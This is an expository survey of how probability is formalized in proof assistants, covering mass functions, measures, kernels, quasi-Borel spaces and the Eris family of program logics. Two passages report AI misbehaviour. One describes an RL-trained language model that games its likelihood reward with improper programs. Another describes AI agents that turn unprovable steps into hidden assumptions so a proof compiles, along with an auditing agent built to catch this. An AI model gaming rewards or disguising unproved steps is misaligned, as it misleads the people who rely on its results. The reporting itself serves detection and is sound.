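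The formal protocol leaves out the argument that two debaters who distrust each other can generate random bits together. In the pen-and-paper protocol, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the two, drop the whole part, and set the bit to 1 if the result is at most Alice's stated probability. If either number is uniform and independent of the other, the result is also uniform, so neither debater can bias the bit alone. Irving's formal version instead draws the bit from a trusted coin, which gives it the same distribution. The project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, also states that the proof does not cover memory use and counts only queries as time.

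### Countable tables

Mathlib's `PMF` type allows infinitely many entries:

```
PMF α := { f : α → ℝ≥0∞ // HasSum f 1 }
```

In Lean's Mathlib, a `PMF α` is a function *f* from α to the non-negative real numbers and infinity, together with a proof that its values sum to 1. The type α may be uncountable, like the real numbers, but a sum of 1 forces *f* to be zero at all but countably many points. Isabelle's `pmf` represents the same distributions as probability measures for which every set is measurable and the outcomes with positive probability have total probability 1.

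To chain two random steps, let *p* be the distribution of the first result and *f*(*a*) the distribution of the second result when the first is *a*. The second result is *b* with probability

Σₐ *p*(*a*) · *f*(*a*)(*b*).

If someone rolls a die and then flips as many coins as it shows, the chance of no heads is (1/6)(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/64), or about 0.164. The rule works for any *f*. De Medeiros and colleagues, whose privacy proofs also use mass functions, don't build the total mass into the type and instead prove separately that it is 1.

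Averages take more care, because a function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib's real-valued sums and integrals return 0 when the true value does not exist. Suppose an accident costs 2ᵏ dollars with probability 1/2ᵏ, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every term adds one dollar to the expected cost, which is therefore infinite. But with a real-valued sum, the user can prove that the expected cost is at most one dollar. Over `ℝ≥0∞`, the same sum is infinite and the false claim is no longer provable. For quantities that can be negative, the user has to prove *integrability*, meaning that the average of the absolute value is finite.

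Shum (2026) ran into this while formalizing a probability textbook in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*. The book defines the variance of a discrete variable with mean *m* as Σ(*i* − *m*)²*pᵢ*. The first Lean version compiled without requiring that the mean or the variance exist, so a distribution with infinite variance could have been assigned variance 0, as if it were constant. Shum's repaired version requires proofs that both are finite. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) guarded against the same problem in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. One of their definitions requires an integral to shrink quickly. They added a condition that the integral exists, because Lean sets an integral that doesn't exist to zero, which would satisfy the requirement.

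### Measures and kernels

A countable table can't describe a uniform real number, so continuous models need measures. Mathlib has measures and integrals, as do Isabelle's libraries and MathComp-Analysis, a Rocq library. For a random step that depends on an earlier result, Mathlib has *kernels*, shown here in simplified form:

```
structure Kernel (α β) where
  toFun : α → Measure β
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
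```

A kernel assigns a measure on β to each input in α, and comes with a proof that this assignment is measurable. It is a *Markov kernel* if every measure it assigns is a probability measure.

The rules for chaining such steps are known as the *Giry monad*, after the mathematician Michèle Giry. As Tassarotti and colleagues set them out, there are two operations. The first, `ret`, turns a value *x* into the distribution that always returns *x*. The second, `bind`, draws *x* from a distribution μ and continues with the distribution *f*(*x*), which gives an event *A* the probability

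∫ *f*(*x*)(*A*) dμ(*x*).

For example, if we draw a number *u* uniformly from [0,1] and then flip two coins that each land heads with probability *u*, both land heads with probability ∫ *u*² d*u* = 1/3.

Measurability guarantees that this integral makes sense. Suppose the second step returns heads exactly when *u* lies in one of the pieces Vitali cut the interval into. That piece cannot be assigned a length, so the probability of heads is undefined. The laws that let users regroup and simplify chains of random steps therefore hold only for measurable functions. Blacquiere (2024) asked on the Lean community's chat why the Giry monad is supposed to be impossible in Lean. This is because Lean's standard interface for monads requires these laws for all functions and has no place for a measurability proof. `PMF` fits the interface, so its users can write random steps as a short program. With general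 measures, users apply the operations by hand and prove measurability at each step.

In the Lean proof by Tassarotti and colleagues about learning a threshold from examples, proofs of measurability make up about a quarter of the code. Most were routine, but showing that a rule's error rate is a measurable function of its threshold required a standard fact about monotone functions that Mathlib lacked at the time. Lean could also derive the measurable sets of *n*-number lists in two ways, from the topology of the space or from the individual coordinates. A short proof that taking a maximum is measurable used the first, while the rest of the argument used the second. The user has to know that the two agree for lists of non-negative numbers.

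### When the total is not one

A value of type `PMF` comes with a proof that its total is 1. General measures can have any total, and languages for statistical modelling are designed to use this freedom. A program in such a language describes how data might arise. It draws the unknown quantities at random and keeps a score, which it multiplies by the probability or density the model gives to each data point. The average score *Z*(*y*) is the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the data *y*, and statisticians use it to compare models. If the program describes a genuine model, *Z* sums or integrates to 1 over all possible data sets, but standard languages do not check this.

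Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, say that a program is likelihood hacking if its scores over all possible data do not total 1. For a single coin flip, a fair-coin model gives each result a score of 1/2. One of the constructs they analyse adds two densities, and adding the fair-coin density to itself gives each result a score of 1, for a total of 2. Whichever way the coin lands, the program then appears to have predicted the result with certainty.

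Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write statistical models in PyMC, a Python library, for data consisting of three yes-or-no values. The reward was the logarithm of *Z*(*y*), the probability a program assigns to the data *y*, so a genuine model can't score above 0. Because there were only eight possible data sets, the researchers could estimate the total probability by adding up all eight values, which should sum to 1. In both training runs, improper programs appeared by the fifth step. Some rewards hit the cap of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. These high-scoring programs added arbitrary terms to the score, sometimes under names such as "regularisation". Programs with positive rewards were still rare when the runs ended after fewer than 30 steps, making up 64 of 17,522 valid programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the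 other.

Dividing by *Z*(*y*) to get a distribution over the unknown quantities given the data would not reveal the problem, because the factor of 2 in the coin example cancels. Karwowski and colleagues restrict the language instead. Programs must observe each data point exactly once, and they may neither add arbitrary terms to the score nor add densities. The score then splits into one conditional density per data point, each of which integrates to 1, so the total is 1. The restriction also excludes some honest users' models. Of 1,163 existing models in the language Stan, 62% fit the restricted version unchanged or with minor edits. Many of the others used "improper" priors, which have an infinite total.

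### Streams of coin flips

Joe Hurd, in a 2003 thesis on verifying probabilistic algorithms with the HOL proof assistant, represented randomness as an infinite sequence of fair coin flips. A random program is an ordinary function that takes the sequence and returns a result together with the unused flips:

program : flips → result × remaining flips

The probability of an event is the measure of the set of sequences that lead to it. Most of the measure theory concerns the distribution of the sequence itself.

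In this representation, a user can state that the sequences on which the earlier sampler for probability 3/10 never stops form a set of measure zero, and can also count the flips used. Each round of four flips ends in a restart with probability 6/16, so the sampler restarts at least *n* times with probability (6/16)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. A `PMF` of the final answers contains only the probabilities 3/10 and 7/10, unless the user adds a counter to the result.

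The extra proof work is to rule out reuse of flips. A function that returned the first flip without removing it from the sequence would give the same answer if run twice, although each answer alone would look like a fair coin. Hurd therefore needed an independence condition on programs, which the basic building blocks satisfy and which chaining preserves. Continuous results are possible but awkward. A uniform real number uses infinitely many flips, so the program has to split the sequence first, for instance into odd and even positions. Some newer program logics, including ones built on the Iris framework for Rocq, avoid this by producing the digits of a real number only when the program needs them.

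### Random functions

A learning algorithm returns a function, such as a classifier. If the training data are random, so is the classifier, and a claim about "the probability that the classifier is accurate" requires choosing which sets of classifiers are measurable. There is no general way to do this. *Formalized Foundations for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Hirata, 2025) recounts that, on the space of all measurable functions from reals to reals, no choice makes evaluation, the map from a pair (*f*, *x*) to *f*(*x*), measurable. Roughly, any one choice limits how complicated the functions can be, while measurable functions have no such limit.

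Users can often avoid the problem by representing functions with numbers. Tassarotti and colleagues had their learning algorithm return a threshold, which is a single number, instead of the classifier it defines. Similarly, a list of weights can represent a neural network of fixed shape. Continuous functions on an interval don't cause the problem either, because evaluation is measurable for the usual choice of measurable sets. Discrete distributions also avoid it, because a `PMF` over functions treats every set of functions as measurable.

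*Quasi-Borel spaces* are a general solution, for instance for programming languages in which random programs can take and return arbitrary functions. Heunen and colleagues introduced them. Instead of choosing the measurable subsets of a space *X*, one chooses which maps from the real numbers to *X* count as random elements, treating the real number as the source of randomness. Three conditions apply:

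- Every constant map is allowed.
- If a map is allowed, it stays allowed after any measurable transformation of the real number fed into it.
- If someone cuts the real line into countably many measurable parts and uses an allowed map on each part, the combined map is allowed.

A random function then counts as allowed if applying it to any allowed random argument gives an allowed random result, even when the two share randomness. Evaluation therefore always takes allowed random inputs to allowed random results.

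Hirata's thesis formalizes this theory in Isabelle, and Hirata believes it is the first formalization. Published accounts omitted the details of a central construction and differed in their definitions, so Hirata had to work the details out. Users of the library must prove that each term belongs to the right space, much as they would otherwise prove measurability. Hirata wrote a tool that automates many of these proofs. The thesis applies the library to programs with function arguments, including a Monte Carlo method, and to a simple example of differential privacy. Vandikas and Sotoudeh, in *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4*, have since built a similar library on Mathlib.

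### An interval of probability exactly ε

The threshold-learning proof also shows why it matters whether a theorem covers atoms. Tassarotti and colleagues describe a blood test that returns a non-negative number, where a patient has a disease exactly when the number is at most some unknown threshold *t*. A learner sees *m* patients with known diagnoses and estimates *t* as the largest value among the sick ones, or 0 if none are sick. The result is a threshold classifier, also called a *decision stump*. The theorem covers any distribution of test values and any ε and δ between 0 and 1. If (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the learned rule misclassifies a new patient with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, 11 patients are enough.

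The estimate never exceeds *t*, so the rule only misclassifies patients whose values lie between the estimate and *t*. The flawed textbook proof chooses θ so that the interval [θ, *t*] has probability exactly ε. If any training value lies in this interval, the estimate does too, so all errors fall within the interval. Each training value misses the interval with probability 1 − ε, so all *m* miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ.

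Sliding the interval can fail when the distribution has atoms. In the earlier example of a fair 0/1 value with *t* = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the interval's probability jumps from 1/2 to 0 as its left end moves past 0.

The repair defines θ as a supremum, the smallest number that is at least as large as every member of a set:

θ = sup { *d* ≥ 0 : P(*d* ≤ *X* ≤ *t*) ≥ ε }.

In the example, only *d* = 0 qualifies, so θ = 0. The interval [0, 0.5] has probability 1/2, which is at least ε, and (0, 0.5], which excludes the left endpoint, has probability 0, which is at most ε. The same two inequalities hold for every distribution for which P(0 < *X* ≤ *t*) exceeds ε. (Otherwise, the error is at most ε whatever the training data.) The first inequality can be proved by taking values of *d* in the set that increase towards θ. The intervals [*d*, *t*] shrink to [θ, *t*], so their probabilities converge to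 the probability of [θ, *t*], which is therefore also at least ε.

The two inequalities can replace the missing equation. Because [θ, *t*] has probability at least ε, all *m* training values fall outside it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If at least one training value falls in [θ, *t*], the estimate is at least θ, so every misclassified value lies in (θ, *t*], which has probability at most ε.

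Assuming continuous distributions can therefore hide an error, just as assuming discrete ones can. If a user had formalized the theorem only for distributions with a density, the textbook argument would have worked, but the result would not apply to blood values rounded to the nearest unit or to any other numbers stored in a computer. A version for finite tables would have exposed the missing interval but would not cover the continuous model that a scientist has in mind. The general version covers both cases and requires the user to deal with both.

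### One distribution or all of them

The logical form of a theorem can show whether it needs general measures. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, study learners that choose among several labels after seeing *n* examples. *L*\* is the error rate of the best rule in a given class, and *d*_N and *d*_DS are two measures of how varied the class is. They prove that the best achievable excess over *L*\* is, up to logarithmic factors,

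√(*L*\* *d*_N / *n*) + *d*_DS / *n*.

A single learner achieves the upper bound for every distribution of examples, so the main Lean theorems behind it allow an arbitrary probability space. When a bad event might not be measurable, the formalization bounds the probability of a measurable set that contains it.

The lower bound means that for every learner there is a distribution on which the learner does at least this badly. Proving it only requires constructing suitable distributions, and the ones used here have finitely many outcomes, which the Lean code describes with weights and finite sums. A finite distribution is also a measure, so the result rules out better guarantees in the general setting too. The learner can be any function from samples to classifiers, measurable or not, so the result covers every learner that the general theory would allow.

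Finite weights also simplified the proof. The written proof computes the conditional distribution of a hidden labelling given the sample. The Lean proof fixes which points the learner sees, groups the labellings that agree on those points, and counts. Within each group, the learner makes the same prediction at an unseen point, and that prediction is right for at most half of the labellings. The Lean proof also replaces a relative-entropy argument with one that uses no logarithms.

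How much a formal proof covers depends on what it assumes and which steps it leaves out, as well as on how it represents probability. The upper bound assumes several results from earlier papers, and the last calculation leading to the displayed rate exists only on paper. The lower bound assumes one combinatorial object from earlier work, and Lean checked an example of it in the smallest case.

### What the general representation costs now

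Formalizing measure theory has taken a lot of work. Hirata's formal proof of the Riesz representation theorem, which links measures to averages of continuous functions, takes more than 2,100 lines, compared with about nine pages in a standard textbook. AI assistants have considerably reduced the work required. Zhang, Lee and Liu (*AI4SLT*, 2026) built a Lean library of about 30,000 lines for statistical learning theory in about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The library covers continuous distributions in many dimensions and random quantities indexed by infinite sets, which finite tables can't express directly.

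The model proved about 15% of the library's declarations alone. For another 30% it worked from a human sketch, and for 40% from a complete proof in ordinary language. The last 15% needed direct human intervention. Without precise instructions, roughly 70% of first attempts failed, and detailed written specifications reduced this to about 15%. The main difficulty was spelling out arguments that textbooks compress into a sentence. In one case, the instructions specified "a Fatou-type argument", a standard way to pass to a limit. Mathlib's version requires a nonnegative function, but the function here, *t* log *t*, is negative between 0 and 1. The model succeeded on the fourth version of the instructions, which explained how to shift the function. Newer models probably need less such help.

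Less effort is saved in checking that the statements are right. Zhang and colleagues found three false statements in their plans that the AI had missed in several rounds of review. The agent kept failing to prove them and suggested larger and larger restructurings, until a human found counterexamples.

Wei and colleagues, whose Lean library covers how statistical estimates behave as samples grow, describe a less visible failure. An AI agent that can't prove a step may add it to the theorem as an extra assumption or hide it inside a definition. The file still compiles, with no unfinished steps or extra axioms. They had a separate agent trace each assumption to the source textbook. This second agent accepts an assumption if the book states or implies it, or if Lean needs it to express the book's claim. Any other assumption must be removed unless a person approves it.

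General measures make this audit harder, because many technical assumptions are legitimate. For example, a Lean proof may need to assume that a density is jointly measurable in the data and the parameter, which a textbook would not mention. One of Zhang and colleagues' main theorems bounds the average maximum of a random process. It has separate conditions on measurability, integrability (that certain averages exist) and continuity, and a reader has to judge whether each belongs there. A theorem about finite weights needs no measurability or integrability conditions, so an unjustified assumption is easier to spot.

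## Choosing a logic for programs that sample

A sampler is usually a program with loops, variables and stored data, so proving a guarantee about it requires connecting this code to the distribution of its results. One can translate the whole program into a table or a measure and calculate with that, but for longer programs it is usually easier to use a *program logic*, a set of proof rules that follow the code one command at a time. An *adequacy theorem* then turns the finished proof into a statement about the program's actual output probabilities. Program logics differ in which programs they cover, how they treat continuous samples, and whether a run that never ends counts as success.

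### Weakest pre-expectations

Take a number that depends on how a program ends, such as the final value of a variable, or 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. The *weakest pre-expectation* of this number is its expected final value as a function of the starting state. For a program *c* and a non-negative quantity *f*, we write it wp(*c*, *f*). Three of the rules for computing it are:

- If *c* sets *x* to *e*, then wp(*c*, *f*) is *f* with *e* in place of *x*.
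- If *c* runs *a* and then *b*, then wp(*c*, *f*) = wp(*a*, wp(*b*, *f*)).
- If *c* runs *a* with probability *p* and otherwise runs *b*, then wp(*c*, *f*) = *p* · wp(*a*, *f*) + (1 − *p*) · wp(*b*, *f*).

Suppose a program flips a fair coin, adds 1 to *x* on heads and doubles *x* on tails. The weakest pre-expectation of the final value of *x* is

½(*x* + 1) + ½(2*x*) = 1.5*x* + 0.5,

so a run that starts from 4 ends at 6.5 on average. If the program does this twice, the second rule gives 1.5(1.5*x* + 0.5) + 0.5 = 2.25*x* + 1.25, or 10.25 from a start at 4. The four equally likely results are 6, 10, 9 and 16, which do average 10.25.

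The weakest pre-expectation of a loop is defined as the smallest solution of an equation. In each round, the earlier sampler for probability 3/10 returns "yes" with probability 3/16 and restarts with probability 6/16, so the probability *q* of an eventual "yes" satisfies *q* = 3/16 + (6/16)*q*, which gives *q* = 3/10. For a loop that always restarts, the equation is *q* = *q*, which every probability solves. The smallest solution is 0, so endless runs contribute nothing.

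If we took the largest solution between 0 and 1 instead, an endless run would count as a success. Both conventions are in use. The largest solution corresponds to *partial correctness*, which means only that the program never finishes with a wrong answer. *Total correctness* also requires the program to finish.

Pre-expectations work well when the state is a few numeric variables. When a program samples from a continuous distribution, the weighted sums become integrals, which automated verifiers handle poorly unless someone replaces them with finite sums that bound them. Programs that build linked data in memory or pass functions to other functions are harder still, because the pre-expectation must describe the whole memory.

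### Error credits

*Error Credits* (Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues, 2024) presents Eris, a program logic for programs that sample. Eris is built in Rocq on Iris, a framework for *separation logics*. An assertion in a separation logic describes resources that part of a program owns, such as a memory cell. Two assertions joined by ∗ describe separate resources, so a proof about one part of the program can ignore the rest. Eris adds a resource that exists only in the proof, the *error credit* ↯(ε), which allows the proof to ignore outcomes with a total probability of up to ε.

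Specifications have the form {*P*} *e* {*Q*}, meaning that if *P* holds before the program *e* runs, then *Q* holds afterwards. By the adequacy theorem, a proof of {↯(ε)} *e* {φ}, where φ is an ordinary property of the result, guarantees that the probability of *e* finishing with a result that violates φ is at most ε. The probability of a crash is also at most ε.

Proofs use credits through three rules:

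- **Spending.** A whole credit, ↯(1), implies a contradiction, so anyone who holds one can close the current case. This is sound because an error bound of 1 is true of every program.
- **Splitting.** ↯(*a* + *b*) is equivalent to ↯(*a*) ∗ ↯(*b*). It is also fine to throw credit away.
- **Conditioning.** When the program draws *n* uniformly from 0, 1, …, *N*, the prover can exchange a credit for an amount *E*(*n*) that depends on the outcome, provided that the average of *E*(0), …, *E*(*N*) equals the original credit.

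De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues, in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, illustrate the rules with the command `rand 3`, which draws from 0, 1, 2 and 3. The goal is to exclude the outcome 0 and have a quarter of a credit left:

{↯(1/2)} `rand 3` {*n*. *n* ≠ 0 ∗ ↯(1/4)}

The prover splits the half credit into two quarters, sets one aside, and for the other chooses *E*(0) = 1 and *E*(1) = *E*(2) = *E*(3) = 0, which average 1/4. If the draw is 0, the prover has a whole credit, which closes the case. Otherwise the second quarter becomes zero and the prover still has the quarter set aside.

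The prover could use the remaining quarter to exclude 0 from a second draw of the same kind. This proves that the probability of drawing 0 at least once is at most 1/2. The true probability is 7/16, and the bound is higher because adding the two errors double-counts the case in which both draws are 0. The conditioning rule can avoid this. Starting from ↯(7/16), the prover chooses *E*(0) = 1 and *E*(*n*) = 1/4 for the other outcomes. The average is (1 + 3/4)/4 = 7/16, and whenever the first draw isn't 0, the prover has the 1/4 required to exclude 0 from the second. Earlier logics that only add the errors of successive steps can't reach this bound.

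Because credits are resources, a data structure can also store them. Aguirre and colleagues model a hash function that assigns a random value to each new input, where a collision (two inputs with the same value) counts as an error. If *i* of *V* values are taken, the next new input causes a collision with probability *i*/*V*, so later inputs need more credit. For 1,000 inputs and 2³² values, the total credit needed is about 0.000116. Calling code can supply the average, about 0.000000116, for each input instead of tracking how full the table is. The hash function's specification stores the surplus from early inputs for use on later ones.

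Another version of the hash function doubles its range as it fills up, so each input adds the same amount to the bound on the probability of error, however many inputs arrive. The bound can still exceed 1 after enough inputs, and it then guarantees nothing about the whole run.

### Runs that never end

Eris is a logic of partial correctness, and Aguirre and colleagues use a small program to show what difference this makes. The program draws *n* from 0 to 3 and returns "true" if *n* is 0 or 1. Otherwise, it flips a coin to set *k* to 0 or 1 and adds *k* to *n*. It returns "true" if the sum is 2, returns "false" if it is 3, and loops forever if it is 4. The program therefore returns "true" with probability 5/8, returns "false" with probability 1/4, and never returns with probability 1/8.

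In Eris, a credit of 1/4 is enough to prove that the result is "true". The prover assigns no credit to *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, and 1/2 to each of *n* = 2 and *n* = 3, to exclude the value of *k* that leads to "false". The endless loop needs no credit. In Total Eris, a variant for total correctness, the loop also counts as a failure, so both values of *k* are bad when *n* = 3 and that case needs a whole credit. The total credit required rises to (0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 3/8.

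The adequacy theorem of Total Eris states that a program whose specification is provable with credit ε has probability at least 1 − ε of finishing with a correct result. If the specification is provable for every positive ε, this probability is 1.

Proving this for a loop takes care. Eris lets the prover assume that recursive calls already satisfy the specification, but this rule would also let one prove anything about a function that only calls itself. Total Eris drops the rule and uses *induction by error amplification* instead.

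Suppose the proof for the 3/10 sampler starts with a credit of one in a million. Each round restarts with probability 6/16. The conditioning rule allows the prover to keep no credit if the round succeeds and multiply the credit by 16/6 if it restarts, because the average credit stays the same. After 15 restarts the credit exceeds 1, and the proof is finished. Any smaller positive starting credit also reaches 1 after enough restarts, so the sampler terminates with probability 1.

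### Continuous samples from a discrete logic

So far, each credit has bounded the probability of one kind of error. Marionneau and colleagues found a way to specify a sampler's whole distribution with credits. For a discrete distribution μ, they prove

{↯(E_μ[*F*])} *e* {*t*. ↯(*F*(*t*))}

for every bounded non-negative function *F*, where E_μ[*F*] is the average of *F* under μ. The specification allows a proof to treat the whole program *e* as if it were a single draw from μ.

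Two choices of *F* show why this is enough. If *F* is 1 everywhere except at *t*, then by the adequacy theorem *e* returns something other than *t* with probability at most 1 − μ(*t*). If *F* is 1 only at *t*, then *e* returns *t* with probability at most μ(*t*). If *e* also terminates with probability 1, the two bounds imply that it returns *t* with probability exactly μ(*t*). The proof tracks how each step of the program changes an expected value, as in a pre-expectation calculation.

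De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues extended this method to continuous distributions in May 2026 with a logic called Continuous-Eris. The only random command in its language is still a draw from finitely many integers. A uniform number between 0 and 1 is a linked list of binary digits, and the list starts out empty. When some other part of the program asks for a digit that isn't there yet, the program flips a coin and appends the result. The specification to prove for this sampler, called `U`, is

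{↯(∫₀¹ *F*(*x*) d*x*)} `U()` {*v*. *v* represents some real number *r* ∗ ↯(*F*(*r*))}.

But `U` returns before flipping any coins, so the number *r* that the credit should depend on does not exist yet. Continuous-Eris solves this with *pre-sampling tapes*, a proof device from an earlier logic called Clutch. A tape is a finite list of results that future coin flips will return. The prover can add a random result to the tape before the flip, applying the conditioning rule as if the flip were happening then. A separate theorem shows that the tapes do not affect the program's behaviour, so they can be erased.

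A finite tape can't contain all the binary digits of a real number. For partial correctness, however, it is enough to consider runs of at most *k* steps, as long as the proof works for every *k*. Each new digit takes at least one step to read, so a run of *k* steps can't read more than *k* digits. In Continuous-Eris, the assertion StepsLeft(*k*) limits the program to *k* more steps, and each step reduces the limit. If the tape contains at least *k* digits, the program can't reach the end and need another digit within that limit, so the proof can treat the tape as if it were infinite.

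The remaining difficulty is that pre-sampling *k* digits selects one of 2ᵏ grid points, so the conditioning rule requires the average of *F* over the grid instead of its integral. This average is a *Riemann sum*, which approximates the area under a curve by adding the areas of narrow rectangles. For *F*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, the integral is 0.5 but the average over the 16-point grid is 0.53125, so the prover is 1/32 of a credit short.

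Another rule covers the shortfall. At any point in a proof, the prover may assume an extra credit of some unknown positive size, "out of thin air". This is sound because if a program's error probability is at most ε plus every positive amount, it is at most ε. The prover then chooses enough digits to make the shortfall smaller than the extra credit. In the example, *k* digits leave a shortfall of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so 19 digits are enough for an extra credit of one in a million. The tape needs the larger of this number of digits and the number that the run could read.

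Discretizing this way does not add to the final error bound, because the program does not use a grid and the proved specification contains the exact integral.

Proofs about code that calls `U` can then use the specification without mentioning digits. To show that the larger of two uniform draws falls below 1/2 with probability at most 1/4, the prover starts with ↯(1/4). After the first draw, the prover holds half a credit if the number is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise. If the second draw is also below 1/2, the half credit becomes a whole one, which completes the proof of that case. The prover must still show that the program's digit-by-digit comparison returns the larger number, but this involves no probability.

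De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues used the logic to verify Charles Karney's algorithms for sampling exactly from the normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, the last of which is widely used in differential privacy. One component produces an event of probability exactly e^(−1/2) without calculating the exponential. It draws uniform numbers between 0 and 1 for as long as each draw passes a test: the first must be smaller than 1/2, and each later one must be smaller than the one before. The chance that exactly *n* draws pass is (1/2)ⁿ/*n*! − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)!. Adding these up for even *n* gives the power series for e^(−1/2), which is therefore the probability that an even number of draws pass. The hardest part of verifying the samplers was finding an exact formula for the distribution of each helper function, because the specifications can't be stated without one.

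A sample is never complete, since the program can always generate more digits, so the adequacy theorem covers the sampler together with a small program that compares the sample with a fraction of the form *B*/2ᶜ. This checking program returns −1 if the sample is smaller and 1 if it is larger. A proof in the logic gives an upper bound on the probability of finishing with the wrong answer in either direction. If the checking program also terminates with probability 1 for every such fraction, the probability of −1 is exactly the probability that the target distribution assigns to smaller numbers. This determines the whole distribution, because there is such a fraction between any two real numbers.

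De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues leave the termination of their samplers to future work, although Karney had proved it on paper. Their method also restricts *F* to piecewise-continuous functions. They assume two facts about integrals as axioms. One is a version of Fubini's theorem for continuous functions, which allows the order of a double integral to be swapped. The other is that applying a continuous function to an integrable one gives an integrable one. Both are standard, so they matter less to the guarantee than the missing termination proof.

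### Continuous Total Eris

Continuous-Eris cannot directly prove that a uniform draw from [0,1] is irrational. To exclude the rational numbers, the prover would choose *F* to be 1 at every rational number and 0 elsewhere. Every grid point *i*/2ᵏ is rational, so the average of *F* over the grid is 1, however fine the grid is. Averaging over irrational points gives 0. Since the sums don't approach a common value, *F* has no Riemann integral, and the specification of `U` does not apply. De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues point out that one can still derive the result outside the logic from the stronger adequacy theorem, but then it can't be used inside a larger Continuous-Eris proof.

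*Lebesgue integration* gives the expected answer. It multiplies each value of the function by the size of the set where the function takes that value, then adds the products, instead of adding narrow rectangles. Here the value 1 occurs only on the rational numbers, which have total length zero because they are countable, so the integral is 0 and excluding the rationals requires no credit.

de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026), in *Iris in Lean*, carried out this proof in Continuous Total Eris, a logic they built in Lean and described in September 2026. A theorem in Mathlib that every countable set of real numbers has measure zero does most of the work. Their language has a command, `urand`, that returns a uniform real number directly. The logic uses ordinary measure theory for the meaning of programs, so it needs neither tapes nor a limit on steps.

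The project began with the older, discrete Total Eris. A team of AI agents produced a first Lean version within a few days. The human researchers then had to replace countable sums with Lebesgue integrals and define which sets of programs are measurable, because a program can now contain a random real number. Changing the definitions breaks nearly every theorem in the discrete logic. To avoid repairing everything at once, the researchers made the measurable sets of programs depend on the measurable sets of real numbers. If every set of real numbers counts as measurable, the old discrete proofs still work. The researchers could therefore add this assumption to every theorem, then remove it from one theorem at a time while the whole project still compiled.

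Continuous Total Eris can also prove termination. De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues used it to verify Karney's normal sampler again and prove that it terminates with probability 1, mostly by adapting the earlier proof and using error amplification for the loops. Continuous-Eris could not support such a proof because it assumes a limit on the remaining steps, which amounts to ignoring endless runs. In a logic of total correctness, that assumption would allow a proof that an infinite loop terminates.

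They then proved four bounds on the probability that the sampler's result lies outside the interval from −*t* to *t*. The table gives the value of each bound when *t* is three and six standard deviations.

| Bound | Formula | *t* = 3 | *t* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | √(2/π)/*t* | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Chebyshev | 1/*t*² | 0.11 | 0.028 |
| Chernoff | e^(−*t*²/2) | 0.011 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mills | √(2/π) e^(−*t*²/2)/*t* | 0.0030 | 2.03 × 10⁻⁹ |
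| True probability | | 0.0027 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁹ |

The four proofs together take fewer than 300 lines because Mathlib already contains most of the probability theory. De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues had proved a similar bound for their Laplace sampler by calculating an integral, but that calculation doesn't work for the normal distribution. The choice of inequality matters for guarantees about rare events. At six standard deviations, Chebyshev's bound is about 14 million times the true probability, while the Mills bound is within 3% of it.

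### Ideal samples and fixed random inputs

Some programs are easier to verify without credits. *Formal Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs* (Sato, Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) presents PPV, a framework mainly for statistical programs. PPV has built-in commands for uniform and normal draws, which return ideal real numbers. Programs can pass functions as arguments, and their semantics uses quasi-Borel spaces, so users don't have to prove measurability. Assertions can include expectations and variances directly, and users can derive results such as Chebyshev's inequality inside the logic from a short list of axioms about expectations.

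One of their examples is a program that estimates an average by drawing *n* samples. If a single sample has variance σ², they prove that the probability of the estimate being off by ε or more is at most σ²/(*n*ε²). For 100,000 uniform draws and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.008.

PPV also handles *conditioning* (unrelated to the rule for credits), where a program restricts a distribution to cases that match an observation. Take two uniform draws and keep only the cases in which the first is below 0.5 or the second is above 0.5. The first draw is then above 0.5 with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Continuous-Eris can't handle such observations, as de Medeiros, Liu and colleagues note. But PPV has no memory that a program can change, so it can't describe a sampler that stores digits as it generates them. Hirata, Minamide and Sato brought PPV's approach to Isabelle in *Program Logic for Higher-Order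 Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) and extended the underlying library to conditioning in a later paper (2023).

*Reparameterization* removes randomness from the program. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) describes a translator that turns a program into a deterministic Lean function *f* whose input *u* is a list of uniform numbers. As with Joe Hurd's streams of coin flips, the probability of an event is the size of the set of inputs that lead to it. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability θ becomes a test of whether a uniform number is at most θ. The translator also combines hand-written proofs for the basic operations to prove that *f* is measurable.

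Tristan and colleagues use a statistical test for unfair hiring as their example. The test compares data with a model in which a minority's selection rate is at least 4/5 of the majority's. The program draws the majority's rate θ uniformly from [0,1] and the minority's rate φ uniformly from [0.8θ, 1], then randomly selects or rejects one person from each group. The researchers wanted to prove that the minority candidate's chance of selection is at least 0.8 times the majority candidate's.

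With θ fixed, we compare the real minority candidate, whose selection rate is φ, with an imaginary one whose rate is exactly 0.8θ, using the same uniform number to decide both cases. Any number small enough to select the imaginary candidate also selects the real one, because φ is at least 0.8θ. The set of inputs that select the real candidate therefore contains the set that select the imaginary one, so its probability is at least as large. This inclusion is the only fact we need about the code. The theorem applies to the model used in the test and doesn't show that any actual hiring procedure is fair.

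This method works best for programs that use a fixed number of random inputs. A program with complicated loops may become harder to understand after translation. Tristan and colleagues suggest applying the method to parts of such programs, such as the calculation inside each round of a training loop, and reasoning about the loop itself with the rules of the Giry monad.

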